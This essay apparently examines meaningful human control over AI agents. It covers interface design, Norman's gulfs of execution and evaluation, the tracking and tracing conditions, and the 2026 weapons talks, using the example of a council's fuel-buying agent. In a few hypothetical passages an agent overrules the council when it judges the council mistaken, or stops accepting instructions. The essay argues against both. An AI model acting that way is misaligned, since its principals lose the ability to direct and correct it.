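# Meaningful human control over advanced machines and the design of the interfaces that direct them

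## Interfaces and what it means to direct a machine

An interface is everything a person uses to tell a machine what to do, see what it is doing, and change or stop it. Steering wheels, speedometers, thermostat dials, settings pages and chatbot text boxes are all parts of interfaces. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) treats interfaces as languages. A person uses one language to describe what they want, for example by setting a switch, and the device displays information in a second, often poorer, language. The comparison is useful because languages differ in what people can say in them. A car's controls have no expression for "get me there before the rain", so the driver has to translate that into speeds and turns.

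Meaningful human control over a machine means that the machine responds to human reasons and that some person can understand and answer for what it does. Much research on interfaces has instead focused on making machines easy to use. An easy interface may or may not provide meaningful control, because someone can easily place an order with little idea of what it contains.

In AI, an agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. Its principal is the person or body it acts for. The provider is the company that supplies the machine and usually designs the interface. Suppose a town council pays for an AI agent to buy the winter's heating fuel for its buildings. The council is the principal, and the company that rents out the agent is the provider. The council officer who types in the request is a third party, because the officer uses the interface to spend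 the council's money for the council's purposes.

### Stating a goal, watching, correcting and stopping

An interface can let a person state a goal, watch the machine work, correct it, and stop it. A designer can supply any of these without the others. A washing machine, for example, lets its owner choose a fabric and temperature and switch it off, but it shows little beyond a countdown and often locks its door during the cycle, so the owner can't remove an item loaded by mistake.

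Hutchins and colleagues proposed two tests of how well an interface lets people state their goals. The first is whether people can say what they want in the interface's language at all, and the second is whether they can say it concisely. Improving an interface on one test can make it worse on the other. An order form with boxes for litres, price and delivery date makes an ordinary fuel purchase quick, but it has no box for "use the local merchant if the difference is small". Hutchins and colleagues also noticed that users come to think in the terms a system offers, so some intentions may never arise. For example, a council that has bought fuel through the same form for ten years may have stopped asking where it comes from.

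How well an operator can monitor a machine depends as much on the form of the information as on its presence. For example, an operator may want to control how fast the water in a tank rises. A gauge that shows only the current level provides enough information, but the operator must read it repeatedly and work out the rate. A display of the rate itself removes that work.

A person can stop a machine on suspicion alone, but to correct it in the middle of a task, they have to know what is going wrong and what should happen instead. However, the usefulness of a stop control depends on when someone uses it. If the council's agent signs a contract on Tuesday and the officer halts the agent on Wednesday, the contract still stands. Halting the purchase in December may also leave a school cold.

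### Operating, supervising and delegating

A clerk who phones five fuel merchants, enters their prices in a spreadsheet and sorts the column is operating tools, and chooses every step. An engineer who minds an automatic boiler is supervising a process, and can compare what the boiler does with a rule set in advance. Delegating to an agent differs from both because the principal names an outcome and the agent works out the steps, including steps the principal hasn't thought of.

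*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes AI systems from conventional software by who chooses the operations. In conventional software, the user picks an operation and the system performs it, whereas the user of an AI system can describe a desired result and let the system determine which operations will produce it. A user who delegates in this way therefore has no list of expected steps to check the actual ones against, unless the interface supplies one.

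*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who knew the subject well delegated more at a time, with about twelve actions per instruction in expert sessions compared with five in novice ones. The percentages are rough because an AI model read the transcripts and judged whether the person or the agent made each decision. They also leave out agents that run without anyone in the conversation.

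Delegation can go much further. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing newsletter post about one of Anthropic's models, describes a trial in which the writer told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of human time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and chose a service that alerts equipment salespeople to upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The writer had not specified the type of business or the sources.

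A common shorthand for such arrangements places the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, provides widely used definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human input. *Human In The Loop*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, applies the terms to civilian systems. There, the person in the loop supplies judgement at particular decision points, and the person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes only in exceptional cases.

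With the council's officer in the loop, the agent would find an offer and wait for approval. With the officer on the loop, the agent would buy while the officer watched and could call off a purchase. With the officer out of the loop, the council would learn of the purchase from the invoice.

The labels describe a person's formal position, though, and indicate little about what that person can do. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a nominal supervisor as fully autonomous, because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns that people who oversee autonomous systems get bored and tune out.

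Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of it while the missile guides itself to the target. Similarly, an officer who approves the final fuel contract is in the loop for that approval, but not for the agent's earlier decisions about which merchants to approach, what to tell them and which offers to drop. The agent may have made most of the choices before the officer sees an approval prompt, which is a request to permit or refuse one proposed action.

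### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

While the loop vocabulary describes the person's position, an older and in some ways more exact vocabulary describes what is between the person and the machine. It comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, whose *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) begins with very simple devices. A person running a bath cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but separate hot and cold taps control neither directly. If *h* is the flow of hot water and *c* the flow of cold, the total is *h* + *c*, while the temperature depends on the ratio of *h* to *c*. To make the water hotter at the same total flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once, in opposite directions. The single-lever tap solved this by using one direction of movement for temperature and another for total flow.

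Norman described two gulfs that a user has to cross, an image he credits to Hollan and Hutchins. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and what the interface lets them express. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what a machine has done and what the person can tell about it. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) divides each crossing into stages. To cross the gulf of execution, a person plans an action, specifies its steps and performs them. To cross the gulf of evaluation, the person perceives what has happened, interprets it and compares it with the goal.

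Norman's own refrigerator illustrates both gulfs. Its two controls, labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", each appeared to set the temperature of one compartment, but they interacted. Norman suspected that one control set a single thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The temperatures took 24 hours to settle after any adjustment, by which time the owner could easily have forgotten what the adjustment was.

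Norman emphasizes the conceptual model, the user's picture of how the refrigerator works, which the labels made false. Essence of Software, a website on software design, objects that the refrigerator was hard to regulate more because it lacked suitable controls than because its labels were misleading. The objection seems right about the gulf of execution, since with accurate labels the owner would understand the machine but still have no knob for the freezer alone. In 1986 Norman acknowledged that the two temperatures "cannot be controlled directly", but he held that a good description would probably have made the task workable. The disagreement bears on AI because a provider may answer a complaint about control with a better explanation, which helps people evaluate what the system is doing but doesn't give them any new way to direct it.

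In the later book, Norman describes a more benign example, a home thermostat that shows the current temperature, the target and whether it is heating or cooling. Before a large change, it also shows a forecast, such as "the room will reach 72°F in 20 minutes". The forecast is more useful than a record of the same change because the occupant can object before the temperature changes.

An AI agent narrows the gulf of execution but does not close it. The officer can type "use the local merchant unless it costs a lot more", which no order form would accept, but can't tell from an empty text box whether the agent will take "a lot" to mean 2% or 20%. The gulf of evaluation has grown, because the agent may exchange hundreds of messages with merchants and then present a one-paragraph summary that it wrote itself. Problems can also take longer to discover. The effect of a refrigerator setting was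 apparent after a day, but faults in a contract that the council's agent signs in September may not become apparent until a delivery fails in January.

Terry and colleagues add a "process gulf", the difference between how a person would do a job and how an AI system does it. Their example is an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually refines it, unlike a human painter. A person who wants to intervene halfway has to work with steps that are nothing like their own. Partly for such cases, they discuss simplified versions of the process that a user can read and edit. They also hold that when an agent's actions are costly or irreversible, the user should be able to check its plan before it proceeds. This would apply to a winter's fuel contract, which is costly and nearly irreversible.

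A feeling of control is also weak evidence that either gulf is small. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of vi, a text editor operated by terse typed commands, who only had to think of deleting a word and it was gone. The commands were still remote from ordinary thought, but practice had made using them automatic. Similarly, an officer who has approved forty fuel orders will probably feel at home with the agent out of habit, whether or not the gulfs are small.

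### The town council and its fuel

The example is an imaginary, fairly small council that uses about 250,000 litres of oil between October and April to heat a school, a library, a swimming pool and a care home. In September the councillors approve a budget and record their wishes that no building go cold and that a local merchant get the business if the extra cost is modest. One officer enters all this through the provider's interface. The agent then gathers offers, negotiates with merchants, some of whom use their own agents, and signs contracts up to a spending limit. The people and systems involved have very different powers.

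| Party | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| The councillors | The budget, the two wishes, the choice of provider | The agent's single steps, which most of them never see |
| The officer at the screen | The wording of the task, the spending limit, approvals, the stop control, so far as the interface offers them | The underlying model, or what the screen leaves out |
| The provider | The model, the interface, the default settings, the rent | The council's budget and its wishes |
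| The fuel sellers' agents | Their offers, the timing of those offers, and the messages that the council's agent reads | The council's instructions |

The councillors have the best claim to direct the purchase but the least direct contact with the machine. The provider has no schools to heat, but it can change more of the arrangement than anyone else, and could do so overnight with an update. The sellers' agents never use the council's interface, but what they write goes directly into the material the council's agent works from.

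These questions matter because agents can now do substantial work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In another experiment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one of them directed over 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days and produced a working operating system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by how long their tasks would take a human expert, which is different from how long the agents run unattended, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Agents' performance is still uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models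 on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

The council may well get its oil at a good price, but its control over the purchase depends on whether the agent's behaviour responds to the council's reasons and whether some person who understands the system can answer for the result. If that control is not real, we have to ask what a town loses by haggling through a machine it cannot fully direct, and what a whole society would lose in the same position. The practical question is what kind of interface would keep the councillors in control of an agent that buys fuel better than they do.

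## What makes human control meaningful

Article 36, a British group campaigning against weapons that select their own targets, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Diplomats took it up the following year, when states began discussing such weapons in Geneva. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes the group's principle that people, rather than "computers and their algorithms", should stay in control of the important decisions about the use of force and so remain morally responsible for them.

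A position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explains why autonomous weapons raise the issue of human control. Once activated, an autonomous weapon strikes when signals from its surroundings match a general description of a target, so the user can't know beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. An officer who tells an agent to buy fuel from any merchant that meets certain terms similarly authorises a purchase without knowing which one it will be, though the stakes are far lower.

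Critics of autonomous weapons could all ask for meaningful human control, even though their objections differed. Some doubted that robots could tell soldiers from civilians, some thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, and some feared a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Kerstin Vignard, writing for the United Nations' disarmament research institute in 2014, thought the phrase more precise than talk of a "loop" and less passive than "judgment". In 2015, Stephen Hawking and about a thousand AI and robotics researchers used it in an open letter calling for a ban. Researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, convoys of trucks and home heating systems.

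The phrase "meaningful human control" spread without a definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that neither policy-makers nor designers had a detailed theory of what it meant, so nobody could derive rules or design guidelines from it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their theory of meaningful human control on an account of when people are responsible for their own actions, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if all their actions have causes. This view suits the subject because if responsibility depended on a special power that only humans possess, handing any decision to a machine would seem to end human responsibility for it.

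According to Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a fair range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this requirement, because they can see a stranger hurt in the street, agree that they ought to help, and still be unable to go out. Second, the process must be the person's own. They must see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them as a result. Someone acting after brainwashing fails this second requirement, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because they chose the method and can't blame the coin for the result.

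Guidance control does not require the power to change the outcome. Fischer and Ravizza illustrate this with a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. The learner steers right, and the instructor does not intervene but would have forced the car right if the learner had tried anything else. The learner guides the car even though it could not have gone anywhere else. This is plausible for learners, but it creates problems when the theory is applied to machines.

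Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, so the two parts of guidance control become conditions on the whole arrangement of people and machines. They present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control.

Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between people and the effects. It must respond to the relevant facts as well. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the truth. If *R* is a reason and *B* is the behaviour it calls for, tracking amounts to two conditionals:

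- if *R* held, the system would do *B*;
- if *R* did not hold, the system would not do *B*.

Both have to be true over a wide enough range of situations, including ones that haven't occurred. A system that works by probabilities can still qualify, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

A good record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Its results were good, but it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The council's agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has bought from the local merchant for three winters, as the councillors wished, but only because that merchant was the cheapest. In the fourth winter the merchant costs 2% more, and the agent stops buying from it. The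 three earlier invoices would not have revealed this problem, but an officer could have found it in an afternoon by testing the agent with invented offers.

The tracing condition concerns people. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one person who meets both of these requirements:

- (a) they understand, or could come to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
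- (b) they understand, or could come to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance should check beforehand that the system will let them do what they may have to do, and that designers should not make this unreasonably difficult to check. The council's officer should make such a check before the agent starts negotiating.

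### Whose reasons, and which kind

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can meet the condition without always following its operator, if it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. This is often sensible, since a self-driving car should obey traffic law even when its passenger disagrees about who has right of way. However, the definition alone doesn't exclude a fuel-buying agent that favours merchants who pay the provider a commission, because the provider's reasons are human reasons too. To exclude it, someone has to judge that the council's reasons are the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such judgements are moral and that people may disagree about them.

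Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, asks which kind of reason a system should track. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they expect rain has a motivating reason to take it, but no normative reason if the sky stays clear.

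Earlier writers had mostly explained tracking in terms of intentions and plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, arranged a driver's reasons on a scale from near to distant: leaving the motorway, getting home, going to bed early, doing well at work. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful but thinks it should contain normative reasons at every level. The argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. A drug addict responds reliably to a motivating reason, the craving, but can't respond to normative reasons, the facts that count against taking the drug. Under the theory, this is why the addict isn't in control. A theory of control over machines that relies on this one for its plausibility should therefore include normative reasons too.

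Veluwenkamp seems right about what the theory implies, but the implication is awkward for the council. Suppose the officer prefers a merchant they believe is sound but who is close to bankruptcy. An agent that tracks normative reasons would buy elsewhere, which would be good for the school. But an agent that acts on what the council has reason to want, regardless of what it asked for, can overrule the council whenever it judges the council mistaken. It would be better for the agent to report the merchant's finances and let the officer reconsider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since they want the system to keep its users' beliefs accurate as well as to act on their reasons. Tracking therefore depends on the interface as much as on the machine's decisions.

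Engineers also need criteria they can check. *Meaningful Human Control* (2022), by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, proposes four design properties and discusses them using the examples of automated vehicles and AI-based hiring. The properties also apply fairly easily to fuel.

| Property | A version for the fuel purchase |
|---|---|
| People explicitly define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate | The agent may buy oil up to the spending limit but may not accept a schedule that could leave the care home short |
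| People and AI agents have appropriate and compatible pictures of the situation | The officer and the agent both take a "modest" extra cost to mean up to 5% |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Nobody blames the officer for accepting a bad offer when the screen hid the better ones |
| Explicit links connect the AI agent's actions to people who know they are responsible | Each contract names someone who knew beforehand that they would answer for it |

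The property about ability and authority goes beyond the tracing condition, which as stated covers a person's understanding but not their power to act.

### Neighbouring ideas

A cleaner who unplugs the wrong server may halt the council's purchase. The cleaner has affected the result but has not controlled it. Even someone who contributes intentionally may not have control if they can't understand what the system can do.

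A person can be in the loop and still lack meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from the defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", and who has neither the information nor the options to affect what matters.

Legal responsibility can exist without control. Some kinds of liability require only a causal connection to the harm, so a contract or a damages claim may bind the council even though nobody there controlled the terms. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a government which declares an officer responsible without giving them that kind of control acts unfairly and may find that courts won't convict.

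Alignment, in AI research, usually means that a system pursues the goals or values people intend it to. People might still be unable to understand or redirect an aligned system, and a system they do control can be used for bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands it, so it is under meaningful human control, and the commander is plainly guilty.

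A good outcome is also weak evidence of control. The council may get cheap oil because prices fell in October. It may also exercise good control and still get a bad result, for instance if it knowingly pays extra to use a local merchant whose only lorry then breaks down.

### Hard cases

A night supervisor has a stop button for an automated process but doesn't know what the process is doing. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, ICRC (2019) listed what a supervisor needs in order to exercise control: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. This supervisor has only the means, so they don't meet requirement (a) of the tracing condition. The system as a whole may still meet the condition, because it requires only one suitable person, who can be somewhere in the system's design history. That result is reasonable if an engineer who understands the process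 is on call, but not if the engineer has left the company, and the condition as stated doesn't distinguish the two situations.

A machine can behave well even if nobody can redirect it. Suppose the council's agent buys oil sensibly but accepts no instructions after September. In January the councillors close the swimming pool for repairs and need less oil. If the agent keeps buying for the pool, it fails to track a reason that has changed. A more capable agent might read the council's minutes, notice the closure and reduce the order unasked. If it responded this way to every change in the council's reasons, and the officer understood it well and accepted responsibility for it, both conditions would be met, although nobody could make the agent do anything it was not already disposed to do. The councillors would be like the learner in the driving-school car, except that if they and the agent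 disagreed about the council's reasons, the agent's view would prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their conditions necessary and do not claim that they are sufficient, so this case doesn't refute them. It does suggest that meaningful control also requires that people can change the machine's course.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people who are nominally in charge of systems they could not have corrected take the blame when those systems fail. They protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally flew.

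Suppose, similarly, that a car's automatic system hands control back to its driver half a second before a collision. The driver may know that people will blame them, and may have read the manual. Tracing gives the right result if investigators follow it back to whoever decided that half a second was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers should study whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to take over when asked. A court or newspaper that stops at the driver, however, will find someone who understood the car and accepted the role. The property from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that ties responsibility to ability and authority protects the driver better, because the driver could not have acted in the time available.

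The same problem arises, less dramatically, when the council officer signs what the agent proposes. The officer knows they are answerable for what they sign, but not how the agent weighed the wish to buy locally. The provider's engineers may know how the agent weighs such things, but they assume that customers check its proposals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone may be acting in good faith, yet no single person meets both requirements of the tracing condition.

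To close this gap, the officer would need to know how the agent treats the council's two wishes, see the best offers it rejected and have a realistic chance to refuse. They wouldn't have to read every message. A yes-or-no approval prompt that appears at five o'clock on the last day of an offer provides none of these three things.

### Objections to the concept

Many people find the concept too vague to be useful. "Meaningful control" also competes with other terms, and PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, lists "significant control", "effective control" and "appropriate levels of human judgement" as possible standards. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the weapons talks that if nobody defines the term, states may build weapons whose oversight is meaningful "only in name", because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions. It warned that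 states may then use that oversight to make the weapons look lawful.

Tracking and tracing remove some of the vagueness, because they provide definite ways to fail. The officer who signs blindly fails, and so does the classifier that looks for snow. The words "relevant" and "sufficient" are still somewhat vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend this by arguing that the standard should vary, since a care robot should respond more readily to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. That is fair, but someone still has to set the standard for each use. The council can do so by writing down which reasons count and how much extra cost is modest. Otherwise, the agent's default settings will determine both.

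Another complaint is that the concept serves responsibility more than control. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as whatever control makes an agent morally responsible. A council might then satisfy the concept by appointing someone to take the blame, without making the machine any easier to steer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipated this and reply that tracing not only helps find a culprit after an accident but also puts people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. The aim is good, but their stated condition doesn't ensure this, since a person can understand a system and expect to answer for it without being able to stop it. The reply works only if the condition also requires that the person have adequate ability and authority.

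The third objection is that a system can satisfy tracking with no one in charge, and Veluwenkamp makes the most careful case for it. Some of the account's supporters hold that tracking helps identify who is responsible. On their view, if the car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp points out that this works only if reasons belong to particular people. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, as when I should visit someone because she is *my* mother, and agent-neutral if it applies to everyone alike. Classical utilitarians, who hold that everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness, think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If utilitarians are right, a car that responds to the driver's moral reasons also responds to the designer's, because the two have the same reasons, so tracking can't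 be used to tell which of them is responsible.

The point doesn't depend on utilitarianism. The councillors, the officer, the provider and any decent fuel merchant all have the same reason to keep the care home warm. An agent that keeps it warm responds to a reason they all share, so its behaviour doesn't show who directs it. Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit them to a disputed moral theory. They could return to tracking motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but they would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to tracing. Veluwenkamp prefers the last reply, and it seems the best of the three because it clearly separates the test of the machine's behaviour (tracking) from the test of whether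 anyone answers for it (tracing).

### The weapons talks in 2026

The philosophical account leaves fairly open when a person must exercise control, and diplomats in Geneva have had to deal with that question. Some scholars hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others think that careful planning under existing military procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree that a person can be in control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could operate lawfully in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

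Human Rights Watch (2025) argued for control at the time of attack, because a commander can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage long before the circumstances are known. The same disagreement could arise over the fuel, since instructions that made sense in September may not suit November's prices.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of government experts, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and was unusually specific about what this involves. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They were to ensure that a weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission without human intervention and that people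 could deactivate it in time. They were also to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and training in what the weapon could and could not do.

The experts adopted their final report in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and the report no longer refers to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Without explainability and traceability, it is hard to see how anyone would establish that the tracing condition holds. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the experts' chair explains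 that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a participant's account from South Korea, describes how "human judgment and control" also became "control and human judgment". The United States led the states that wanted the new order. Egypt objected that judgement gives control its meaning, and that with "control" first and no "human" attached to it, a state might claim to comply by fitting the machine with a safety device. Ireland and Norway won an additional sentence stating that however a state exercises control, human beings need to judge which measures the law requires and carry them out in practice. This partly addresses Egypt's worry, since a safety device can't make that judgement.

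States interpret even the agreed words differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself which forms of control to use. Austria wanted humans always to remain in control, and wanted a common rule to avoid a patchwork of national interpretations.

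The treaty's members then met in November to decide what to do with the report. On 18 November the Red Cross committee was still using the original phrase in the title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which appeals to states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Three days later the conference agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility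 is "not closed", but a consensus rule allows states that oppose a treaty to block it.

In the same week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his fuller version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's version, in which Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

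Any agreement between these two governments matters, but Bessent's wording is weaker than the Geneva draft's. "Involved" describes a person's presence, so an officer who orders an operation to begin is involved in it even if machines choose every target afterwards. "Major" leaves out smaller operations, and Bessent did not say which operations count as major. Xi's phrase "under human control" is stronger, but it came without an explanation of what counts as control.

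### A four-question test

The tracking and tracing conditions and the power to intervene, which the hard cases showed was missing, reduce to four questions about any arrangement of people and machines.

1. **Can the person express the aim?** A machine can't reliably respond to reasons that never reach it. The person needs a way to state what they want, including the exceptions and priorities, and to revise it when their reasons change.
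2. **Can the person see what matters?** They need enough information to tell whether the machine is acting on their reasons or merely producing results that look right. This may be much less than a full record of what the machine did.
3. **Can the person change course in time?** A stop control, a correction or a refusal counts only if it takes effect before the damage is done, and only if the person has the authority to use it.
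4. **Can the person answer for the result?** They must know beforehand that they will have to, and they must have had enough understanding and power for it to be fair.

"The person" may be a group, and different members may answer different questions. The councillors can set the aim while the officer watches the agent. But at least one person must be able to answer yes to both the second and fourth questions, or the split between the programmers and the commanders returns. The first question must also be asked about the right people. If the agent lets the provider express its aims very precisely and the council only roughly, the provider has the better claim to be in control.

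The answers are usually matters of degree and can change during a single task. On the day the agent receives its instructions, the officer can rewrite them, ask how the agent understands "modest" or cancel the task. Once the agent has signed a contract for the winter, the answer to the third question is close to no, and a fuller report in January would not change that. The officer therefore needs good answers to the first two questions before the agent signs.

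## Telling a machine what is wanted

An interface's expressiveness is how much of a person's intention it can convey. A stop button conveys one message, a thermostat dial conveys a few dozen messages about temperature, and a text box accepts any sentence.

An argument from 2022 treats expressiveness as part of the alignment problem. It has three premises:

1. People can steer a machine only through notations that they and the machine share.
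2. The text prompt is a coarse notation for this purpose.
3. Coarse notations make increasingly complex models harder to steer.

If all three are true, people who design interfaces to AI systems are also working on alignment.

Mathematicians would get little done without modern symbols, and office workers depend on the computer file, which they can copy or delete without knowing how the disk stores it. Prompts are harder to handle than these older tools. People learn rules of thumb for wording them, but they can't make an answer slightly more cautious as they would turn up a dial. Prompts were also already helping to align models. The developers of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, opened conversations with about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, much of it about being truthful and respectful.

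The first premise is too strong if "notation" has its ordinary meaning. Providers also steer models by training them, and a council can limit its agent by putting only £200,000 in the account the agent pays from. Stretching "notation" to cover training data and bank balances would make the premise nearly trivial. A narrower and more plausible premise is that once the provider has trained the model, the customer directs it mostly through the interface.

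The second premise combines two claims, that text can't express enough and that its effects are hard to predict. The first looks weak. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory. When the instructions fully stated the goal, the context and the limits, the agents stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs.

The second complaint has better support. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but this behaviour was fragile. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as prompts listed more of them. Newer models probably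 handle long instructions better, but a provider's update can still change what a customer gets from the same prompt.

The third premise is the least certain, since a more complex model might need less steering. To test it, we need to know what information an interface has to convey, and how much.

### The result, the process and the evaluation

Terry and colleagues divide an exchange with an AI system into the user's input, the system's processing and its output. The interface may need to give people something different at each step.

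At the input step, users need to specify the result they want, including any constraints, and check that the system has understood. The council might specify 250,000 litres by April, with no building going cold. The agent could reply that it will treat an extra cost of up to 5% as "modest", and the officer could correct the figure. An agent that understands the request correctly could still negotiate badly.

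People may care how a machine carries out a task. The council might forbid its agent to invent rival offers as a bargaining tactic, even if such offers would lower the price. People may also want to control particular steps, such as which merchants the agent contacts first.

At the output step, people need to evaluate the result. Terry and colleagues distinguish between verifying that an output meets the objectives and understanding it. The officer can verify that a contract is within budget without understanding why the agent turned down a cheaper one. Verification can also be hard. Twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify all of the computer's calculations.

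People can't always specify the process beforehand. Terry and colleagues give the example of someone who wants an image generator to avoid certain sources but doesn't know which sources to name until the system shows what influenced a picture. Similarly, the councillors may discover they object to a merchant's supplier only when they see the supplier's name.

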